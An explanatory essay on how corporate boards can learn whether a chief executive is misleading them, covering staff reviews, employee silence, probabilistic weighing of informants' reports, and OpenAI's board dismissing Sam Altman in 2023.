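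The Swiss bank UBS suffered heavy losses in the 2008 financial crisis. Manzoni and colleagues note that its board, made up of business dignitaries, lacked banking expertise and did not press management on its holdings of complex mortgage-related securities. Crédit Suisse's directors knew far more about finance, and they persuaded the bank to reduce its holdings while UBS was adding to its own. Crédit Suisse's chief executive was also less established, which may have made him easier to persuade.

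The UBS directors did not need to understand the securities in detail to ask why something supposedly risk-free earned so much money. The banker at the test bench can similarly ask how many trials the team has run since the repair, which of her colleagues disagrees with her, and what result would make her delay the launch. If the answers still leave him unsure, the board can hire an outside brake specialist to join him.

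Expertise does not help directors who have already made up their minds. At the retailer Home Depot, eight of the ten independent directors in 2006 were current or former chief executives, and outside observers rated the board highly. The directors knew that store employees were complaining about bureaucracy and that senior executives were leaving in large numbers. In Manzoni and colleagues' account, the directors admired their chief executive, Bob Nardelli, so much that they found the complaints easy to discount. They expected staff to object because they had hired him to impose discipline, and revenues and profits had doubled. Before talking to staff, a director would do well to write down what answer would change his mind and show the note to a colleague who will remember it.

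## Staff reviews of the chief executive

A 360-degree review is an appraisal that collects views from a person's subordinates and peers as well as superiors. A chief executive has no peers inside the company, so the respondents are normally the directors and the employees who report directly to the chief executive. If a director starts interviewing staff instead, he or she has to decide whom to call, and people soon notice the calls. The review avoids these problems by asking a fixed group of people at a regular time.

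### The steps of a review

The chair, or the head of the committee that sets executives' pay, usually commissions the staff review of the chief executive. The chief executive can also commission one through his own coach, to find out how to do his job better. The coach then works for him, so the directors should settle beforehand how much of the result they will see.

If all seven direct reports take part, nobody has to choose among them, so the chief executive cannot leave out the head of engineering. The board might also want to hear from people one level further down, who are closer to the test bench. There are dozens of them, so somebody has to select a few, and that person should not be the chief executive.

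The board then decides between a survey and interviews. An online form with scores from 1 to 5 takes little time and lets directors compare one year with the next. An interviewer can ask what an executive means by "a poor listener" and get an example, but interviewing seven executives and nine independent directors for an hour each takes sixteen hours, not counting the write-up.

Whoever runs the review sees the raw answers. If the personnel department runs it, the department's head will read her colleagues' criticisms of her own boss, so an outside facilitator is safer. But the facilitator normally writes the summary too, and can soften the answers just as the managers softened the brake results. At the vehicle maker, the summary should go only to the independent directors, because the finance chief, who sits on the board, is one of the seven respondents. The chair then tells the chief executive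 what people said.

### Fred Wilson's procedure

Fred Wilson, an American venture capitalist, describes his method in *Reviewing The CEO'S Performance*, on his blog AVC. The board sets a regular date for the review and keeps to it. A coach or other outside facilitator interviews all the chief executive's direct reports, gives the results to the directors, and then interviews the directors. The facilitator compiles a report for one or more directors, including the chair if there is one. The chair, perhaps with the head of the pay committee, goes through it with the chief executive, and they discuss pay at the same meeting.

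Wilson collects the staff's reviews before the directors' because some chief executives are good at managing their board and bad at managing their team. Directors who have seen only confident presentations learn what the team thinks before they give their own opinion. But their opinions are then no longer independent. If the staff call the chief executive intimidating and the directors then agree, the report may count one observation twice. The facilitator could prevent this by asking each director to write a few lines before sharing the staff's answers.

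In a later AVC post, *CEO 360s*, also published by his firm USV (2023), Wilson suggests adding a few employees from the next level down and some investors who are not on the board. He has seen boards love a chief executive whose team hated him, and boards underrate one who led the team well. A review can therefore protect a good chief executive as well as expose a bad one. Wilson writes that he frequently sees good team leaders who struggle with their boards, but he gives no figures, and he recommends a review service in which his firm has invested. He also lets the chief executive's own coach run the process, which is more suitable for a chief executive who wants to improve than for a board that has doubts about him.

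### How many boards ask the staff

Most boards do not ask the chief executive's direct reports at all.

| Survey | Respondents | Took feedback from direct reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hay Group and Agenda, August–September 2015 | 147 | 30% |
| Nasdaq, 2024 | More than 870 | 24% |
| Nasdaq, November–December 2025 | 701 | 19% |

The 2015 figure comes from a survey of directors and senior executives by Hay Group, a management consultancy, and Agenda, a publication for directors. Dyrda (2016) summarised the survey in Becker's Hospital Review's *12 key thoughts and metrics on CEO performance evaluation*. Directors gave feedback at 94 per cent of the organisations, and 76 per cent gathered it in executive sessions. A board that relied only on those sessions heard nothing from the staff. According to Human Resources Online's *What today's CEO performance appraisals are missing*, the publishers concluded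 that boards were missing an important source. They also cited evidence that one-to-one meetings produce more useful feedback than executive sessions or surveys, but only 28 per cent of the organisations scheduled them.

The fall in Nasdaq's figure from 24 to 19 per cent may partly reflect who answered each year, and Hay Group surveyed a different mix of organisations. The figures still give no sign that the practice is spreading. Nasdaq sells services to boards, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps in how they work. In its latest survey, 75 per cent of respondents said their board assessed the chief executive against the goals in his pay plan, slightly fewer than the 78 per cent in Nasdaq's *2024 Global Governance Pulse Report* (2024). Another 7 per cent said their board did not evaluate the chief executive.

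Large companies commonly review other managers this way. Kim (2016) cites a 2009 estimate that 90 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used feedback from several sources. Many of them probably exempt the chief executive, who reports to a part-time board.

The *2013 CEO Performance Evaluation Survey*, by the Stanford Graduate School of Business and The Miles Group, a leadership consultancy, covered more than 160 chief executives and directors in North America. Ten per cent of companies had never evaluated their chief executive. Where boards did, employee satisfaction and turnover counted for only 2.5 per cent of the assessment.

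In the survey, 83 per cent of directors thought the evaluation process was effective, compared with 63 per cent of chief executives. Almost half of the chief executives disagreed with nothing in their evaluation, which made David Larcker, a Stanford professor who worked on the survey, doubt that boards were pushing them. All the directors said they would mark down a chief executive who was not open with the board, but they could do so only if they noticed the lack of openness.

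### Improving the chief executive or judging him

A board can use a staff review to help the chief executive improve, or to decide whether to cut his pay or replace him. People answer differently depending on which purpose they think it serves. In London and Wohlers (1991), 34 per cent of employees who had rated their managers said they would have given different ratings if the company had used them for formal appraisal instead of development. Up to 24 per cent said they would have done so if the ratings had not been anonymous. Antonioni (1994) found that employees who had to give their names rated their managers higher.

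In a review meant for the chief executive's coach, the head of engineering might write that he reacts badly to bad news and that people have stopped bringing it to him. If she believes the same review will decide whether he keeps his job, she may leave this out, because he will look for the author if he stays. The head of sales, who hopes to succeed him, may exaggerate a similar criticism. Directors cannot assume that the two distortions cancel out.

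In the 2015 survey, 58 per cent of organisations used a formula to link the evaluation to the chief executive's pay. Wilson's procedure also links the two. He reasonably argues that directors should consider performance before setting pay, but his respondents know that the chief executive's pay depends on their answers. A board could instead run one review for the coach and another for itself at a different time of year. Staff would probably be franker in the first, but the board would learn less from it.

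The board should tell respondents the purpose of the review before they answer, and keep to it. It should also warn them that the facilitator will pass any report of serious misconduct to the independent directors, even if the review is meant for coaching. Directors who learn of a hidden safety problem, for example, can hardly ignore it just because the review had another purpose.

Saylor's *CEO Performance Evaluation* cites Rivero and Nadler's (2003) view that the chief executive's attitude determines whether an evaluation is useful or just for show. That is reasonable for coaching, since nobody can coach a person who won't listen. But a board reviewing a chief executive it distrusts needs a process that works without his enthusiasm.

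### Accuracy and later improvement

Researchers know little about how accurately employees rate their bosses. Doyle, in *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, noted that few studies had tested this, although companies increasingly use the ratings for formal decisions. Accuracy is hard to test partly because nobody has a true score to compare the ratings with. An executive may rate the chief executive low because he is a poor leader or because he refused her a budget. Agreement among seven executives helps, but they attend the same meetings and may share the same grievance.

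*Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007) reports an experiment in which business students played supervisors and rated an invented subordinate. When the work was poor, they were more lenient if they expected to give the feedback themselves or had seen the subordinate's rating of his own work. Scores were highest when both conditions applied. The result may not carry over from students rating a subordinate to executives rating their boss, but it is still a good reason to keep the chief executive's self-assessment away from respondents until they have answered. In the 2015 survey, 68 per cent of organisations used such a self-assessment.

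Studies of whether feedback improves performance usually report an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between the average results of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ:

*d* = (average with feedback − average without feedback) / standard deviation

CEBMa's *REA Feedback Main Findings* cites an analysis by Kluger and DeNisi (1996) of 131 controlled studies of feedback, with 12,652 participants. The average effect (*d*) was 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, about 66 per cent of people who get feedback do better than the average person who doesn't. But the effects varied widely between studies and came from feedback of every kind, so 0.41 is not an estimate of the effect of staff reviews.

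The evidence on reviews by several groups of colleagues is less encouraging. Baldwin (2012) followed 5,128 people through four rounds of such feedback over three years. They improved substantially less than Smither and colleagues had suggested in a 2005 research review.

Even when a manager's scores rise after feedback, the feedback may not be the cause. A manager who scores poorly after an unusually bad year will probably score higher the next time without any feedback, which is called regression to the mean. In a 1995 study, Smither and colleagues found that weak and middling managers improved after feedback from subordinates while the best declined, and that regression explained part of the pattern. Managers who received feedback were no more likely to improve than those who did not.

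*A 25-Year Review of Research on Feedback in Organizations* (2024) concludes that the field as a whole has made no "coherent and cumulative progress". Most of this research tests whether managers get better at their jobs. A board that doubts its chief executive's honesty needs to know whether a review would reveal that he was hiding something, and a rise in his average score would not show that.

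### How an average reveals a score

Anonymity is hard to provide when the group is small. Suppose the vehicle maker's summary gives a separate average for each kind of executive, and the technical group consists only of the head of engineering and the head of manufacturing. If the head of engineering gives the chief executive 2 for openness and the head of manufacturing gives 4, the summary shows an average of 3, and each of them can work out the other's score.

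When only two people submit scores, each can work out the other's by doubling the average and subtracting their own. If the average is 3 and the head of manufacturing gave a 4, he knows the other reviewer gave a 2, and she can work out his score the same way. The chief executive can't tell the individual scores from the average alone, because a 3 could come from two 3s, a 2 and a 4, or a 1 and a 5. But if the head of manufacturing mentions that he gave a 4, the chief executive can work out her score too.

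Even if the summary leaves out the technical group's average, readers may still be able to work it out from other figures. Suppose the summary reports an average of 3.7 for all seven direct reports and 4.0 for the five outside the technical group. Seven times 3.7 is 25.9, so the seven scores must add up to 26, since everyone gave whole numbers. The five scores add up to 20, which leaves 6 for the two technical executives. Their average is 3 again, and each can subtract their own score to find the other's, as before.

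A facilitator can prevent this by reporting one average for all seven. Each person can then work out only the total of the other six scores, which reveals little unless nearly everyone chose the same end of the scale. The directors would not see that the technical executives are unhappier than the rest, though the facilitator could tell the chair privately.

Written comments are harder to keep anonymous. Suppose one reads, "In March he told us to move the brake results to an appendix," and only the heads of engineering and manufacturing were with the chief executive when he said it. If the head of engineering wrote the comment, the head of manufacturing will know, because he didn't. The chief executive has only two people to suspect and may recognise her phrasing.

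The facilitator could change the comment to "He sometimes plays down bad news", which protects the employee who made it but gives the directors nothing to check. It would be better to ask her whether the chair may hear the original. The directors could then ask for earlier drafts of the March papers, which would show that the brake results were moved, so they wouldn't have to rely on her word.

Criticism can also have less effect when it is anonymous. In *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations*, managers changed their behaviour less after negative feedback that employees had volunteered anonymously than after signed feedback. Making feedback compulsory reduced the difference, plausibly because a manager can dismiss an anonymous volunteer as a malcontent more easily than someone who had to answer. A board should therefore require all seven executives to respond, which also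 prevents anyone from drawing attention by taking part.

Some advisers prefer feedback that isn't anonymous. In *The Problem with Anonymous Feedback*, the executive coach Ed Batista (2017) explains that he stopped offering 360-degree reviews because he found it more useful to prepare leaders for difficult conversations with their staff. In McKinsey's *Top executives need feedback*, an adviser describes persuading a reluctant chief executive to ask at least five direct reports, one at a time, how he could be more effective. They first told him he was doing "fine", but after some prodding and awkward silences he learned, among other things, that he seldom asked them questions. This is a good way for a willing chief executive to learn about his habits, but the directors learn nothing unless he tells them what he heard.

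### Joshi's objection

Other critics think the usual review achieves little even when people answer honestly. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *We’re Doing CEO Feedback Wrong*, Joshi (2024) calls the standard procedure "largely a wasted opportunity". He argues that chief executives have heard about their strengths and weaknesses for decades, so another list teaches them little. The respondents are about twelve directors and senior managers, who mostly comment on how they get on with one another. The chief executive then receives the three most frequent or most strongly felt complaints, whether or not they matter to the business.

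Joshi proposes three changes. Interviewers should first ask what the company needs over the next year, and then what the chief executive should do differently to meet those needs. The board should also hear from some people outside the inner circle, such as the head of cybersecurity or important customers. And the chief executive should tell colleagues what he is trying to change, so that they can remind him.

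His best example is "Stefan", the head of an asset management firm, who had known for years that people found him intimidating and saw no reason to change. When interviewers began by asking about the company's needs, respondents described a growing number of risk management failures. They said employees were afraid to bring such problems to Stefan or to the deputies who copied his manner. Stefan started asking his team what was going badly and rewarding people who told him.

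In another case, customers and suppliers described a chief executive and her team as complacent, and she asked why nobody had told her before. The cases come from Joshi's own practice, with names changed and no comparison group. Joshi founded a firm that advises chief executives, so he stands to gain from more elaborate reviews.

His first argument is about what the chief executive gains from a review. Stefan already knew he was intimidating, but his directors may not have known that fear was keeping risks from reaching the top, which would have been a reason to trust their board papers less. A review can therefore be useful to the board even if the chief executive learns little from it.

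Joshi recommends that the chief executive and the chair agree on the respondents, which would make a review worse for oversight. Agreement is sensible when both want to improve the company, but a chief executive with something to hide could propose a loyal head of sales and object to an engineer who knows about a brake defect. To guard against this, the chair could let the chief executive add names but not remove any.

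### What direct reports cannot see

Respondents to a review can report only what they know. If the chief executive is secretly negotiating a job with a possible buyer of the company and none of his seven direct reports knows, all seven can honestly praise him. Directors can learn something from that praise about how he treats them, but nothing about the negotiations. Any direct reports who helped him hide something have their own reasons to leave it out.

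Direct reports may fail to recognise a lie to the board, because they don't know what the chief executive told the directors. Suppose the head of engineering told him in March about brake failures in trials, and in April he assured the board that the trials had gone well. She was not at the April meeting, and the directors never saw her report. If a review asked whether he communicates openly, she and the directors might all rate him highly. A factual question would work better, such as which serious problems in her department he has known about for more than a month. The directors could compare her answer with what he told them.

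A facilitator's summary can leave out problems that respondents report. If two of the seven know about the brakes and each has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning them, there is a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one does. But if the summary includes only points made by three or more people, the directors won't read about the brakes. Counting how many people agree is a fair way to judge behaviour everyone can see, such as whether the chief executive interrupts in meetings, but it works poorly for concealment because perhaps only one person was in a position to notice it. The board should tell the facilitator in advance to pass on any specific claim about safety or honesty, even if only one person made it.

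Most reviews also leave out people who have resigned. A chief executive who drives out his critics can get better scores each year, because the executives who remain are those who could work with him. The facilitator can correct for this by interviewing everyone who left a senior post since the last review. They no longer depend on him for their jobs, though some will hold a grudge or want a reference.

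## Why employees stay silent and how much their accounts prove

Suppose the head of engineering reports failures in the brake trials to the chief executive in March, then hears in May that he told the directors the trials had gone well. Her concern is justified and serious, and she has a director's telephone number, but she may never call.

### What a senior employee stands to lose

The chief executive can dismiss a senior employee who calls a director about faulty brakes, and the employee may lose more in shares than in salary. Senior employees often get much of their pay in shares that vest over several years, and they receive each batch only if they still work there on a set date. If she has $3 million in unvested shares and sees a one-in-five chance that the call will get her dismissed, her expected loss is $600,000. She may lose money even if the directors believe her, because the share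 price could fall when a board removes its chief executive. Faulty brakes on the road would cost shareholders far more, but that loss is uncertain and may come after she has sold her shares.

She may also be loyal to him, perhaps because he promoted her over better-known candidates or stood by her when an earlier project failed. That loyalty will incline her to interpret what he told the board innocently, for instance by assuming that he meant only the latest trials.

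Then she has to guess what the directors would do. They chose the chief executive, so they may thank her, ask him about it and accept his answer. She would then have taken the risk for nothing, and he could probably work out who talked. If four other executives know about the brakes, she can also tell herself that one of them is better placed to call.

Employees also notice what happens to colleagues. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, officially for mishandling sensitive information, and that the three feared the affair had made others less willing to disagree openly.

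### Interviews with people who kept quiet

Most research on silence is about people well below board level. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from finance, consulting, advertising and other industries who were also part-time business students at a large city university. In interviews of 25 to 45 minutes, the researchers asked them whether they had ever felt unable to raise a concern with a superior, and why.

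Thirty-four of the 40 employees had kept quiet about something they thought important, and only about half generally felt comfortable raising problems at work. They most often avoided talking about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 per cent mentioned this), which is what a director with doubts about the chief executive needs to hear about.

The table gives the fears and beliefs behind their silence. Many people gave more than one reason. The last column suggests how a director might respond to each reason; these suggestions are not from the study.

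| Fear or belief | Share of the 40 | What a director could do |
|---|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% | Talk to many employees, so that a conversation marks nobody out |
| They would damage a relationship | 27.5% | Keep the source's name from the chief executive where possible |
| Nothing would change | 25% | Tell the employee later what the board did |
| They would lose their job or a promotion | 22.5% | Have the board decide on any dismissal or pay cut |
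| Somebody else would suffer | 20% | Ask what happened before asking who was to blame |

Fear of a bad reputation came slightly ahead of fear of punishment as a reason for staying silent. Milliken and colleagues explain that coworkers trust a "troublemaker" less, leave her out of discussions and stop helping her. She then does her job worse, which seems to confirm the label. A board can forbid the chief executive to dismiss an employee who speaks up, but it can't make her coworkers cooperate with her.

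Silence also spreads among employees. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to say nothing by watching what happened to people who spoke up.

The sample was small and young, and everyone in it was recalling past events. About a third of the 40 attributed their silence to a lack of experience or rank, but the head of engineering has both. However, she may be more ambitious than they were. Milliken and colleagues cite older studies in which employees filtered bad news most when they wanted promotion and distrusted their boss, though the evidence is inconsistent.

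### Speaking to someone two levels up

To the head of engineering, the board is her boss's boss. Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, studied how leaders above the immediate boss affect employees' willingness to speak up. They conducted 89 interviews at one high-tech multinational, in two manufacturing units and two research units that had scored very differently on speaking up in a company survey. Employees cited leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss as a reason to think speaking up was risky or pointless.

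Employees' reasons for staying silent varied with the leader's seniority. Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the study, reports that futility outweighed fear by about 1.8 to 1 when employees talked about their immediate boss, whom they expected to be unable to act. With more senior leaders, fear was the bigger obstacle, and employees who expected no response attributed it to lack of interest. Much of the fear was deference to rank and had little to do with anything the leader had done. A test engineer may therefore fear even a director who has never harmed anyone, and the director probably needs to talk with her several times before learning anything useful.

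Detert and Treviño also found that hotlines, ombudspersons and scripted meetings with senior leaders may make employees feel less safe, because they imply that speaking up is dangerous. One employee asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" However, interviews at one company cannot show whether people report fewer problems where a hotline exists. *Leadership in layers*, a review of research on leaders above the immediate boss, found that most of the studies are not designed to establish causes.

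NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. Feeling powerless played a key role in employees' silence. Senior executives have plenty of power over their own departments, but they may feel they have very little over a chief executive whom the board admires. If so, directors will have to show that they act on what they hear, as well as protect these executives from retaliation.

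### Informants with something to gain

An employee who does call a director may have a personal motive. The head of sales may want the chief executive's job, and the head of manufacturing may have lost a fight over his budget. The head of engineering may want a record, before anyone is hurt, that she reported the brake problem in March.

None of these motives makes a claim false. The controller failed three times in forty trials whether the employee reports it out of duty or to protect herself. Because speaking up is risky, the only people who do it may be those with something to gain, and a director may have to wait a long time for a disinterested informant.

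Managers seem to give less credence to people who have a stake in what they report. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than 2 million reports that over 1,000 listed American companies received through internal reporting systems between 2004 and 2017. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), they write that management was 47.7 per cent more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one. They suggest that people seldom pass on petty complaints about things that happened to someone else, and that eyewitnesses to serious wrongdoing may not report it because they took part. Second-hand reports are also more often about accounting or business integrity, according to Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019).

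However, "substantiated" only means that management accepted the report. In later experiments, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, found that managers gave first-hand reports less credit because they suspected self-interest, so some of the gap may come from managers' suspicions rather than the facts. The same caution applies to figures from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems. In its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, the median organisation substantiated 44 per cent of its reports, but organisations substantiated only 16 per cent of retaliation reports. Retaliation may be hard to prove, or companies may be reluctant to find that it happened.

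A second-hand account gives directors good reason to investigate further before they rely on it. OpenAI's board had reason to consider this after relying on Ilya Sutskever, some of whose information came from others.

### The weight of one report

How much a report of deception should change a director's mind depends on how much more likely the report is when the chief executive is deceiving the board than when he is honest. Suppose there is serious deception at 100 of 1,000 companies like the vehicle maker, so the starting chance is 10 per cent. A senior employee reports it to a director at 40 of those 100 companies. Somebody also reports deception, through a mistake or a grudge, at 10 per cent of the 900 honest companies. Directors therefore receive 40 true reports and 90 false ones, so any given report has a 40 in 130, or 31 per cent, chance of being true.

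The calculation is shorter in odds, which set the two possibilities side by side:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if true ÷ chance of the report if false)

The odds of deception start at 1 to 9. A report that is four times as likely if the deception is real as if it is not raises them to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 ÷ (4 + 9), again 31 per cent. Only the ratio matters, so reporting rates of 20 and 5 per cent would give the same answer.

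One employee's report has tripled the chance that the chief executive is being deceptive, but honesty is still more likely. The directors therefore have ample reason to ask for the test logs, but far too little evidence to dismiss anybody.

An informant's motive affects the ratio. A rival might report deception 60 per cent of the time when it is real and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't. His ratio is 2, so his report raises the chance of deception from 10 to 18 per cent. A loyal colleague might report deception only 5 per cent of the time when it is real and 0.5 per cent of the time when it isn't. Her ratio is 10, so her report raises the chance from 10 to 53 per cent. Directors will seldom get a report from a loyal colleague, but it should worry them more than one from a rival.

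Nobody knows these percentages for a real company, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. A director who starts at 2 per cent should reach only about 8 per cent after one report with a ratio of four.

### A second report

Now a second employee reports the same deception. Assume that the two reports are independent, meaning that once we know whether the deception happened, one report doesn't make the other more likely. Of the 40 companies with a true first report, 40 per cent, or 16, produce a second. Of the 90 with a false first report, 10 per cent, or 9, produce a second. The chance of deception is now 16 in 25, or 64 per cent.

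If the second employee only repeats what the first told him, he speaks at all 40 companies where the report is true and all 90 where it is false, so the chance that the report is true stays at 31 per cent. A director who mistakes the repetition for a separate account will wrongly conclude that the chief executive is probably lying.

Doubt about whether the second report is independent removes most of the gain from having it. If there is an even chance that the second employee is repeating the first, both report at 28 of the 40 companies (20 repetitions and 8 independent reports) and at 49.5 of the 90 (45 and 4.5). That gives 36 per cent, much closer to the figure for one report than for two.

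Even employees who have never talked to each other may not be independent sources. If the three failures came from a faulty sensor, two engineers who read its output on different days will make the same mistake.

### The weight of silence

Employees' silence can be weak evidence that a company is honest, though directors may take it as good news. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies are deceptive and that five employees at each of those 100 know about the deception. Each independently has a 10 per cent chance of telling a director, and nobody at any company raises a false alarm. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so directors hear nothing at 59 of the deceptive companies and at all 900 honest ones. Deception is present at 59 of those 959 companies, so silence lowers the chance of it only from 10 per cent to about 6.

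The assumption that employees at honest companies never raise false alarms makes silence count as much as it can as evidence of honesty. If they sometimes did raise them, silence would be less common at honest companies and therefore slightly weaker evidence of honesty.

Each of the five may also decide whether to speak by watching the others, as many of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees did. If so, and there is a 10 per cent chance that all five speak and a 90 per cent chance that none does, their silence lowers the chance of deception only to 9 per cent.

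Telling a director that the chief executive lied takes more courage than telling a manager about a colleague's expenses, so a 10 per cent chance of speaking is plausible even though general willingness to speak up is much higher. IBE's *Ethics at Work 2024* (2024), a survey of more than 12,000 workers in 16 countries, put that willingness at 64 per cent. Among those who had not spoken up about misconduct, 34 per cent feared for their job and the same share expected no corrective action.

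Silence would be much stronger evidence against deception if directors could make speaking easier. If each of the five had a 50 per cent chance of speaking, all five would keep quiet at only about 3 of the 100 deceptive companies, and hearing nothing would lower the chance of deception to about 0.3 per cent. A director can make speaking somewhat easier by asking questions. An executive who would never volunteer the brake results might still be unwilling to lie when a director asks her how the trials went.

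### Two biased advisers

Employees who speak up can exaggerate, and a director may wonder whether consulting a second executive who also has an interest in the outcome would help. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied this problem in *A model of expertise* (2001).

In their model, a decision maker must choose an action, and the best choice depends on a fact that he does not know but both advisers know perfectly. Each adviser wants him to go somewhat further than is best, or not as far, and everyone knows what each adviser wants. The advisers speak in turn, and the second hears the first. Speaking itself carries no penalty, nobody can produce documents, and the decision maker cannot commit in advance to how he will respond.

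An invented example shows why one biased adviser holds back. The brake problem is equally likely to have any seriousness from 0 to 100, and the best response equals that number. The head of engineering always wants a response 10 points tougher. If the directors believed her exact figure, she would add 10 to it, and they know this. The most she can credibly tell them is whether the problem is below or above 30, so they cannot tell a 35 from a 95. They respond with the middle of the range she reports, which is 15 or 65. At exactly 30 she would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from either one. Below 30 she prefers 15 and above 30 she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie about which range the problem is in.

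A second adviser who also wants a tougher response does not help, because he has no wish to correct an exaggeration. Krishna and Morgan proved that the decision maker never gains from consulting both advisers when they are biased in the same direction, but always gains when their biases are opposed. The head of sales, who wants the launch to go ahead, will object if the head of engineering overstates the problem. If he concedes that the brakes are dangerous, the directors can believe him because the admission goes against his interest. A single round never reveals the whole truth, but a longer debate in which the advisers can rebut each other may.

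The result depends heavily on the assumption that both advisers know everything. Two engineers who both want to delay the launch may have run different trials, so the second may still have facts to add. The director may also misjudge what an adviser wants. For example, the head of sales might secretly want the launch to fail because he hopes to replace the chief executive.

Later models with different assumptions give different answers. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a second adviser can help even if he is at least as biased as the first, and the decision maker prefers equal biases to opposite ones. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* considers advisers who must spend effort or money to gather facts and can then hide them. The decision maker may do better with one biased adviser than with several, even if they are biased in opposite directions, because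 each has less reason to investigate when others are doing so. A director who asks three executives to look into something runs the same risk, though it matters less if they already know the answer.

A director choosing a second source should therefore look first for someone who learned about the matter separately. Among people who know the same things, the better choice is someone whose interest is opposite to the first source's.

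### Testing an account

A director has heard that the chief executive knew about the brake failures in March and hid them from the board in April. He should first ask who witnessed each part. The head of engineering witnessed the first part because she gave the chief executive the results. She heard about the April board meeting only from the finance chief, but the directors were there and can check their notes and the minutes.

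Each document supports only part of the employee's claim. The test log can prove that the brakes failed, but not that the chief executive knew. To show that he knew, the director needs evidence such as the message in which the employee sent him the results, and preferably his reply. A note she wrote from memory in May is still her own account. If she hands over six messages, she has chosen those six, so the director should ask for the whole exchange. If she told the chief executive in a corridor, there may be no record, and the director then has to depend more on other witnesses.

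A director should ask every informant "How do you know?" and trace each answer back to somebody who was present. Five executives may tell him the same story about what happened in March. Suppose each account is four times as likely if there was deception as if there was none. Five independent accounts would then raise the chance of deception from 10 per cent to 99 per cent. If all five executives heard the story from the head of engineering, their accounts would raise it only to 31 per cent, the same as a single account. Small details, such as the same wrong date in several accounts, can reveal a shared source.

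The chief executive's reply is also evidence if it includes something the director can check. For example, he might say that the team traced the failures to a faulty sensor before the April meeting, and that he has the repair report. A flat denial proves almost nothing, because honest and dishonest chief executives both deny such things. Suppose that 60 per cent of honest chief executives could give an explanation that holds up, but only 10 per cent of dishonest ones could. If two independent reports had brought the chance of deception to 64 per cent, such an explanation would lower it to 23 per cent, and the lack of one would raise it to 80 per cent.

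As in Krishna and Morgan's longer debate, the director should take the chief executive's answer back to the head of engineering before the board decides. The head of engineering may know that the repair report is about a different sensor.

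## What OpenAI's directors heard from senior staff in 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, after two senior employees told them that he misled and undermined his own executives. The directors gave him no chance to answer, and four days later they agreed to rehire him.

Much of the detail comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk helped found the company and gave it $38 million in its early years. Witnesses gave depositions (recorded testimony under oath) in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the evidence in the spring of 2026.

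### Six directors, three of them employees

The board of the charity that controlled OpenAI had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora, Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

The three independent directors held half of the board's six votes, so they needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman if Altman and Brockman opposed it. Sutskever was also a main source of the case against Altman.

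In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for a year or more. He waited because it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. RTÉ reported from the trial that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports only that he had been thinking about his concerns for that long. The deposition fits the second version better, because in it he said he collected the documents after the independent directors asked for them.

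The independent directors saw little of the company between meetings. Sutskever remembered seeing McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and he did not think Toner attended every meeting in person. He did not talk with either of them often in 2023.

### What Altman told the directors and what he left out

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee him. Shivon Zilis, then also a director, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the release. Zilis has four children with Musk, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

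A dinner conversation led D'Angelo to another omission. According to Toner's deposition, quoted at length in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), other founders and investors asked D'Angelo how OpenAI's startup fund worked and whether it had conflicts of interest with OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board for an explanation, and in the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. Toner objected that Altman had been sitting on the board as someone with no financial interest in OpenAI.

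The directors also came to doubt what Altman told them about safety. In the winter of 2022 he assured them that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of press reporting. Microsoft had also tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Altman and Brockman did not mention this during a six-hour board meeting, and an independent director learned of it only when an employee took her aside in a hallway afterwards.

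In her deposition, McCauley agreed that six incidents contributed to the dismissal.

| Incident | How the directors knew |
|---|---|
| Altman's delays over adding an AI safety expert to the board | They took part in the discussions |
| His assurance that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 | He told them, and Toner asked for the documents |
| His silence about the test in India | An employee told one of them |
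| His failure to warn them of ChatGPT's release | They saw it in public |
| His claim that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board | McCauley knew what she had said |
| His claim that the legal department had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review | They saw screenshots from an executive |
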